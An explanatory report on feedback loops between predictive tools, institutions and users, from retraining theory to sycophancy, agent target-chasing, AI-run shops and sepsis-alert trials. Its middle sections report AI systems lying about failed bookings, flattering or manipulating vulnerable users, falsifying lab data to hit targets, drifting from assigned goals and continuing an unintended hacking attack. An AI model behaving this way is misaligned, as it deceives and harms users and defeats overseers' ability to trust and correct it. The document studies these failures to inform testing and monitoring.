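| Model | θ | Predicted clicks, type 1 | Actual clicks, type 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before launch | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.230 |

The stable model predicts the click rate exactly, while the optimal model exaggerates it, predicting 70% when the actual rate is 65%. The optimal model still has the lower average error because its exaggerated predictions push the click rates of the two types of visitor further apart. This makes each visitor's behaviour easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

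### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

In this general result, ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. Changing the settings by one unit moves the distribution of cases by at most ε, measured by how far the cases would have to shift, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best values. A high γ means the data pin down the best settings firmly. β (beta) limits how much a small change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, which determines the direction in which training moves the settings.

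Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If ε = 0.2, β = 2 and γ = 1, that factor is 0.4, so at most about 1% of the original distance remains after five rounds. For the news site, the factor is ε = 0.25, so each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance.

If people respond too strongly to a tool's predictions, retraining can keep reversing them. A navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers fill it. The retrained app predicts a jam, so drivers stay away and the road is clear again. The same could happen in the ward with the early warnings. After a successful year, its records show that 10% of patients in both groups deteriorated. A model retrained on these records would rate everyone as low-risk, so doctors would stop the early treatment and the emergencies would return.

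Retraining can settle on a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. When ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β in this example, retraining converges smoothly while the performative risk rises with every round. The example is artificial, and the stable and optimal models can be close together if the model only weakly affects the data. But it shows that a model can be bad even if retraining no longer changes it. The radiotherapy model, for instance, is stable after one round of retraining, even though 20 more patients have died.

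### Accuracy from making people easier to predict

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means changing the data into something easier to fit. Suppose the news site is using the stable model and considering a switch to the optimal one. On the site's current visitors, the optimal model would have an error of 0.237, which is worse than the stable model's 0.232. The optimal model's error would fall to 0.230 only after its predictions had changed what visitors do.

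Ordinary retraining would therefore not choose the optimal model, the one that steers, because that model looks worse on the data the site already has. But the site would choose it after testing both models on separate groups of live visitors for long enough and keeping the more accurate one.

Choosing between models by their accuracy after deployment would change the site's effective objective. The stated objective might be to help people find stories they enjoy, and the training target is accurate prediction of clicks. Choosing this way adds an aim that nobody wrote down, to make visitors more predictable, and doesn't measure whether they enjoy the stories. Under the optimal model, type 1 visitors click on sports 65% of the time instead of 60%, and the others 35% instead of 40%.

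Prediction error also doesn't measure whether a change is good for people. In the radiotherapy example, the average squared error falls from 0.24 before the new policy to 0.20 after retraining. This improvement comes entirely from the extra deaths, because outcomes are easier to predict in a group where 80% die than in one where 60% do.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning software starts to exploit such opportunities. In one experiment, programs had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for one number made the other constant on the next step, and therefore easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then ran many programs in parallel and, using the same measure of error,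 regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large groups of programs, this selection often favoured ones that made worse predictions now but had easier ones later.

They also simulated a news recommender. Simulated readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first, and used the site less if they disliked the recommendations. Adding the selection step made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and so did the mix of people using the site. The audience typically ended up with only one type of reader.

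Krueger and colleagues' simulation is good evidence that a firm can alter a system's effective objective by changing how it selects models, even if the training target stays the same. It is no evidence of how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers built the influence on readers into it. As a possible remedy, they moved each program between separate copies of its environment so that it did not benefit from its own influence. This largely worked with the random numbers but not with the recommender. A related problem can arise when users' ratings train a language model, since the model can get better ratings by changing what users want.

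Influence can also be the purpose of a tool. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and its predictions do not come true. An institution should therefore decide which outcomes its tool is meant to change and in which direction, and judge any influence against that decision.

### What the mathematics leaves out

The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what happened earlier. Police records do not behave like this, and in the urn model the long-run division of patrols can depend on the starting balls and the first few draws. Readers' interests may also persist after a site replaces its recommender. Researchers have extended the theory to systems whose earlier states affect later data, but an institution cannot assume that returning to an old model will undo the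 effects of the newer one.

The theory also assumes that only the model changes the data. In practice, populations age, laws change and new competitors appear. Even without such changes, the institution can observe D(θ) only for models it has used. It can retrain towards a stable point with the data it has, but to find the optimum it must predict how people will respond to a new model or try that model on them. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records to simulate retraining, but they had to supply a formula for how applicants would respond.

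Their convergence proof requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point, which most neural networks don't have. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) drop this requirement by assuming that the data depend on a model's predictions, not directly on its settings. This is more realistic, since loan applicants respond to a refusal, not to the model's settings. But they need a stricter limit on how people respond. They assume, for instance, that one model cannot lead to kinds of cases that would never occur under another. This assumption could fail if a new tool prompted applicants to submit documents nobody had submitted before.

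### Detecting a loop in practice

An institution usually can't estimate ε, β and γ for its own tool, but it can look for each loop directly. It should first record, for every case that might enter the training data, which version of the tool was running, what score it gave, what staff then did, and how anyone learned the outcome. A police department whose records don't distinguish incidents residents reported from those officers discovered can't apply Ensign and colleagues' correction.

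To find a recording loop, the institution needs some outcomes that do not depend on the tool's outputs. Suppose a lender approves 200 randomly chosen applicants from just below its cut-off, and its model predicts that 160 of them will repay. If 184 do, the model has underestimated repayment among people whose repayments the lender would otherwise never have seen. Some of these borrowers will default, so the lender should set a limit on the loans beforehand. A police department could send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen areas, or compare its records with a survey of residents about crimes they have experienced.

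For outcome loops, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a different comparison, a trial that randomly chooses which doctors or other caregivers can see the model's predictions and compares how their patients do. Such a trial would show the harm in the radiotherapy example and the benefit of the early warnings, whereas the AUC pointed the wrong way in both cases. Comparing results before and after a launch is easier, but other changes at the hospital could explain any difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest models that estimate how a patient would do with and without a treatment, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know.

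To detect feature loops, the lender can watch for applicants bunching just above a cut-off. It should also check whether they repay as often as people with the same scores did before the cut-off became known. If they repay less often, some have probably raised their scores without becoming better borrowers.

Software that monitors data for drift can detect that the data have changed, but not whether the tool changed them. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment to test whether it did. For a fixed period, the institution replaces the model's predictions with arbitrary ones, giving one prediction to every case in one group and a different prediction to every case in another. It then swaps the two predictions, and repeats this many times. If a kind of case regularly becomes more common while it receives a particular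 prediction, the predictions are probably the cause.

The method detected most loops in artificial data when the loops were strong enough or the periods long enough. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop, although the statistical test was set at 1%. Its designers tested it only on data where they had created any loops themselves. An online shop could try it on product recommendations, where a bad prediction does little harm. A hospital or court could not responsibly give out arbitrary risk scores to check for loops, and would do better to vary who sees the real scores.

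Such experiments are worth running only for some tools. Fybish and Susnjak propose sorting tools by how strongly their predictions influence events and how serious the consequences would be. A model that forecasts rainfall does not affect the rain, whereas one that helps decide who receives radiotherapy needs a trial before anyone retrains it. Whatever the tool, the institution should keep its pre-launch data, even when they look out of date, because they are the only records the tool cannot have influenced.

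## Tracking how user feedback and instructions change a language model

Most of the loops described so far change the records that an institution later uses to retrain its tool. A language model's behaviour can also change without retraining, sometimes within one conversation, because the model responds to the text it receives. To explain such a change, an institution needs to distinguish the model's weights from its context. The weights are the model's trained settings, which stay the same until the developer releases a new version. The context is the text that the software supplies with each request, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages.

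### Four ways that use can change the answers

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' questions. Its answers could change by any of four routes.

| Route | What changes | Who gets different answers | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model on users' ratings | Weights | Everyone who uses the new version | Go back to the old version |
| The hospital rewrites its standing instructions | Context | All the hospital's patients | Restore the old instructions |
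| The software stores memories of a patient or retrieves documents | Context | That patient, or anyone whose question brings up the document | Correct or delete the stored text |
| The model sees the results of its own earlier actions | Context | Anyone affected by what it does next | Clear the history and repair any files it changed |

The routes can also combine. If the developer trains the next version of the model on the hospital's conversations, something that began as context ends up in the weights.

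Memory is the easiest route to overlook. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examines memory systems that extract short snippets from a conversation, retrieve those that seem relevant to a later one, and insert them into the model's context. A patient who once mentioned distrusting vaccines might therefore get different answers about them months later. The study found that memory can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

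In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) tested models using two weeks of context from each of 38 users. Adding a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement the most, including by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context did not come from a user, so personal information cannot fully explain the effect. The sample is small, and the effect varied between models.

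To find out which route caused a change, the hospital can extend the usual check of rerunning old cases. It first reruns them with only the original instructions in the context. Any difference in the answers at this stage probably comes from the developer. It then adds the new instructions, the memories, the documents and the history one at a time. It should ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

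### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

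OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

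OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how small changes can add up. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. The flattering answer scores higher once that share passes one-third. Two changes that each raised the share by two percentage points would therefore leave the honest answer ahead if made separately, but would put the flattering answer ahead if made together.

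OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the update. The user trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training.

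OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April it rewrote the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier version's weights, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people come to regret being flattered, though some may stay satisfied with flattery for years.

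These are a company's early explanations of its own mistake, and they do not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. They are still good evidence that a developer can release a model with a serious behavioural fault after the model has passed its tests and trial users have approved it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Organisations whose staff used ChatGPT could therefore have seen its advice change without knowing why. They should ask their supplier for notice of updates, or for a version that stays fixed until they have tested the update themselves.

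### What models learn from easily pleased users

OpenAI's accounts don't establish how much training on user ratings could change a model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

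Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

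Because it is unrealistic for every user in therapy to reward bad advice, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language were the same as before training.

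A random sample of conversations could miss the problem too. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98^50). The reviewer would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An institution that knows which users are likely to be vulnerable should sample their conversations separately.

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, and both worked only in part. The first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the model behaved little better as a therapist, but it scored higher on safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the model stopped lying about failed bookings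 and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and did not involve real users. Their models were small, though the harm also appeared with a larger one of 27 billion parameters. The experiments are therefore good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they do not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

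In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a milder version of the pattern when they trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The simulated audience chose between two messages, and training favoured the winner. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose by 188.6%, but only from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the one exception, disinformation in the other model's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

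El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions that one model wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons, so what it had learned from simulated customers also worked on real people. A firm that tracked only its sales would have considered the training a success.

### Chasing a number without any retraining

A model can also learn from results while its weights stay fixed. Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this in 2024 under the name "in-context reward hacking". *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that a model pursuing an objective through repeated rounds of deployment can pursue it too hard and cause harmful side effects. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that the model adapts through its context and the feedback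 it receives.

Suppose a clinic asks a model to write appointment reminders and shows it each week's reply rate. A polite reminder gets replies from 40% of patients. The model tries a more urgent one and gets 50%, then hints at a serious illness and gets 60%. After seeing all three results, it writes something even more frightening. Nobody has retrained the model or told it to frighten patients, and starting again with an empty history might well restore the polite reminder. A test that asked for only one reminder would not have revealed the problem.

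Newer experiments have measured how current models behave under pressure to hit a target, though without such repeated rounds. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, most from 2026, on 40 simulated jobs. In one job, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they passed the eligibility check, and described this as correcting the data.

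Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. When the researchers later showed the models their own conduct, seven of the 11 that had committed violations rated it unethical in at least 82% of cases. A model's answers to questions about ethics therefore poorly predict how it will act when it has a target to meet.

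The setting also mattered. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when they prepared results for a journal, but in only 4.5% when they did a very similar job for a grant renewal. Newer models do not necessarily behave better. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, though it fell in five of the nine product families the researchers compared. An institution should therefore test a model in the role it will have, and again after an upgrade.

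Li and colleagues designed the jobs to elicit violations, and other language models judged the results, so these rates do not predict how often violations will occur in real workplaces. But each model did the same jobs, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate.

An agent may also gradually abandon the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) tested agents that traded shares when making profits conflicted with reducing emissions. Under pressure to switch goals, every agent drifted to some extent, but much less when it had firm instructions to ignore competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most recent models resisted such pressure well, but often drifted when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted. An institution that upgrades its model but keeps the old agent's logs and notes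 may therefore carry over some of the old agent's behaviour.

### Claude runs a shop

Customers and colleagues can also put pressure on an agent without meaning to test it, or just for fun. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

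Claudius's customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some items away. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed with requests for metal cubes, which Claudius bought and then sold at a loss. Another pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Although its stated objective was profit, it acted more as if its goal were to please whoever was talking to it.

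Claudius refused when employees asked it to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. Customers could easily influence some of the agent's conduct, but not all of it, without any change to the model's weights.

*Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up report by Anthropic, says that the company then switched the shop to newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks.

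After Seymour Cash was appointed to supervise the other agent, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, so the fall in discounts overstated the improvement. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so Seymour Cash provided little independent judgement.

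Anthropic credits much of the improvement to the required checks, which made prices higher and delivery estimates more realistic. This is plausible, but the company also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. Employees could still fool the agents. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job.

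By June 2026 the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that Luna recommended the dismissal and people reviewed it and carried it out, so Stan's headline overstates Luna's authority.

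These are press reports about one shop. No rigorous field study of such agents inside an ordinary organisation seems to have appeared in 2026, so nobody knows how typical Claudius and Luna are. Their lapses suggest that an institution should have the software supply important rules every time rather than rely on the agent to look them up, because an agent can follow a policy in its notes only if the software puts that policy back into its context.

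### Can models and users lock in each other's beliefs?

Qiu and colleagues argue that people and language models influence each other, and that the two influences can reinforce each other. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them. Developers then train the next model on what those users write. The researchers' lock-in hypothesis is that this loop will eventually make a population settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

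Their mathematical model has N members, one language model and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person combines their own observations with the language model's estimate, which they treat as independent evidence even though it already includes what they told the language model earlier. They then report their combined view back to the language model, which counts their evidence again.

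Let λ₁ be how much weight the language model gives to each person's reported confidence, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the language model's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. False beliefs become locked in when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.1. If the language model's confidence rises by one unit, each person's confidence rises by 0.1. When they all report back, the model's confidence rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 units. Its confidence doubles each round, while real observations arrive at a steady rate and soon have almost no effect on its estimates. Any error in the early estimates then becomes permanent. If λ₁ were 0.05, each one-unit rise would lead to a further rise of only half a unit, so the feedback would fade and the estimates would approach the truth.

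Having many users makes the condition easier to meet if the weight the language model gives each person does not shrink as more people are added. If it gave each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the left side of the formula would equal λ₂, and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the language model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows. People can also check facts elsewhere, and models can learn from sources other than their users' opinions.

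The researchers also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. The authority's only information was what those people believed. Opinions moved to one extreme on every topic. But the same small language model played both the people and the authority, and neither received outside evidence, so the simulation left out much of what might prevent lock-in.

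Their evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

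This is suggestive, but something else could have changed around the same time as the updates. Also, people whose messages contain a narrower range of ideas may not hold narrower beliefs, let alone false ones. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and want experiments that randomly vary what a chatbot tells people. The mechanism is credible, but the size of its effect is not yet known.

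Double counting could cause trouble on a smaller scale within a single institution. Suppose an AI scribe wrongly records that a patient has asthma, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. Another AI tool later finds the note and includes asthma in a summary of the patient's history. The next doctor sees two documents that agree, although both come from the same mistake. Labelling each statement with its original source would let the doctor see that there is only one piece of evidence.

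### Is it enough to align a model before release?

Before releasing a model, developers try to align it, or make it act according to human intentions or values. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment before release cannot guarantee safety. People disagree about values, and AI may itself change the values by which people later judge it, much as a performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Even with a fixed standard, no general procedure can verify that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Systems that behave well individually may still cause harm when they interact with each other or with institutions that have their own incentives.

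The argument about verification is weaker than it appears, because it relies on mathematical results about the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-defined aims under restricted conditions. A hospital needs good evidence about how the model will behave with the tasks and patients it will deal with, rather than proof that it will behave well everywhere.

The main reply to Großmann is that well-trained values can withstand local pressure. Claudius refused dangerous requests from the same people who talked it into giving discounts. Claude Opus 4.7 falsified nothing in the 80 runs in which Li and colleagues tempted it to, and most recent models resisted direct pressure in the share-trading experiment. If training can make refusals this stable, then training before release matters a great deal to how a model behaves once deployed.

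This reply has limits. Li and colleagues tested only 40 scenarios, so they could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.7 would fail in up to about 9% of similar ones. Other models failed often, and even those that resisted direct pressure could inherit drift from another agent's history. Großmann also cites an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents continued an attack they had recognised as unintended, and one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

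Stable values also help less when the weights change. Williams and colleagues found that a few rounds of training on user ratings undid part of a model's earlier safety training. An organisation that trains a model further on its own customers' ratings can't assume that the developer's safety tests still apply.

A trained trait can itself be the problem. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made poor business decisions because it had been trained to be helpful. This trait persisted through new models, new tools and the addition of a chief executive. It suits an assistant that answers questions, but a shopkeeper has to refuse some discounts. The developer could not have settled this before release without knowing what job the model would do. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) similarly argues that people should evaluate a model together with its users and institutions, because together they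 shape its values.

More stable goals are not always better. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents that hold firmly to a goal could be more dangerous if they deceive or manipulate people, since current agents' inability to stick to a plan limits the harm they do. Institutions also need to be able to correct an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal.

Alignment before release seems necessary but not sufficient. It can prevent a model from helping with serious harm in many settings, which a deploying institution would struggle to do alone. But it cannot determine what a particular hospital or shop should want, or stop managers from giving the model a bad target. A hospital could reasonably rely on a developer's evidence that its model refuses to explain how to make a poison, but it would need its own evidence that the model still gives frightened patients accurate answers after six months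 of memories, new instructions and requests for higher satisfaction scores.

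## Testing and monitoring the tool and the institution together

The hospital can get that evidence only by studying the model together with the staff who use it. A correct warning helps only if someone notices it, did not already know about the problem, and can do something useful in response.

A hospital that compares only the accuracy of two models can miss a larger gain from changing how staff respond to warnings. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients for sepsis, and 40 of them develop it. The model flags 24 of the 40 in time, but doctors already suspect sepsis in 12 of those. Staff act on 8 of the other 12 warnings, and acting early saves one patient in ten, so the model saves 0.8 lives per 1,000 patients. A better model that flagged 32 of the 40 would save about 1.1 if nothing else changed. The old model would save 1.2 if staff acted on every warning.

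### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at Michigan Medicine then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis.

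Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which do not show exactly when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A warning that comes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be accurate, but it doesn't help. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study whose researchers suspected that the model was partly detecting doctors' own suspicions of sepsis from the records.

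A randomised trial of the same product had better results than these findings. Over five months in 2019, MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned nearly 600 emergency patients to have their sepsis alerts either shown to doctors and pharmacists or hidden. Case Western Reserve University reports that flagged patients received antibiotics significantly faster when staff could see the alert. Patients whose alerts were shown also had more days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, which identifies the tool as Epic's, reports that they spent fewer days in hospital, but the differences in length of stay and in deaths were not statistically significant.

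The trial was small and took place in one hospital system. The model may also have been more accurate there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the first version in different places produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. But MetroHealth, unlike Michigan, tested an alert that also went to pharmacists. The trial is therefore evidence for alerting doctors and pharmacists together, and a hospital that sent the same alerts only to doctors could not count on the same benefit.

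Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version was trained to predict a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital could train it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It performed better than the original at every site, but results varied a lot between sites.

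| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of its alerts were false than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. At Michigan, the researchers excluded the 30% of sepsis patients who became ill within an hour of arriving, because these patients had no blood count yet and the model's scores are unreliable without one.

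Staff could see the alerts during this study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect was probably small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff when they ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used in training it was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when sepsis is suspected.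 Some of the model's accuracy still seems to come from predictions made after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis.

Neither study measured whether patients did better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared patient outcomes in one health system before and after staff could see the scores. After the launch, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a model trained on earlier patients. The tool may not have caused this large difference, because the period before the launch included a whole winter, while the period after it ran only from late August to 26 December. The study also covers about 195 hospital stays a day before the launch and 111 a day afterwards, so the two groups of patients may have been quite different. The result is a reason for a hospital to run a trial.

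### What to randomise

Trial designers can randomise individual cases, the staff who handle them, or whole sites. MetroHealth randomised cases, which is usually the simplest method and gives the most precise result for a given number of patients. But the same doctors treat both groups, so the tool can affect patients in the comparison group too.

This contamination can bias the result in either direction. If doctors learn from the alerts to think of sepsis earlier, patients whose alerts are hidden will also get faster treatment, and the trial will understate the benefit. If doctors come to rely on the alerts, they may look less carefully when none appears. Patients whose alerts are hidden will then do worse than they would have before the tool arrived, and the trial will overstate the benefit. The fall in detection among Polish colonoscopists on days without AI is an example of such reliance,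 if the tool caused it. An institution can check for both effects by comparing results for the patients whose alerts are hidden with results from before the launch.

Randomising staff reduces contamination, though colleagues still talk to each other and share patients. Randomising sites reduces it further, and it is the only one of the three that can capture changes in a whole institution, such as new roles, a manager's new target or applicants learning to game a rule. The cost is statistical. Patients at one hospital resemble each other, so each additional patient there provides less new information. If each site contributes m patients and ρ (rho) measures how similar patients at the same site are, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

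1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If a trial randomises 20 hospitals with 100 patients each, and the intra-cluster correlation (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 randomised individually. Contamination may require a smaller increase in sample size. If comparison patients receive 30% of the tool's benefit, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of the true one, and the trial needs about twice as many patients (1 / 0.7²) to detect it. A state that wants to know how a risk score will affect its courts should randomise courts, but a hospital could reasonably randomise patients and accept some contamination if it wants to know only whether an alert speeds up treatment.

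An institution can also alternate periods with and without the tool. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues switched the allocation every seven days at one hospital for a year. This keeps staff and patients broadly similar across the periods, but doctors will not forget within a week what they learned from the alerts. If every site will eventually get the tool, managers can introduce it in a random order and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. This costs little more than an ordinary launch and separates the tool's effect from seasonal changes that affect every site.

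Many institutions also add staff when they launch a tool, as Duke did with the nurses who followed up its sepsis alerts. A trial that compares wards with both the tool and the nurses to wards with neither can't show whether the software makes a difference. The trial also needs wards with the nurses but not the tool, perhaps using a simple checklist. If those wards do as well as the wards with both, the hospital should keep the nurses and cancel the software.

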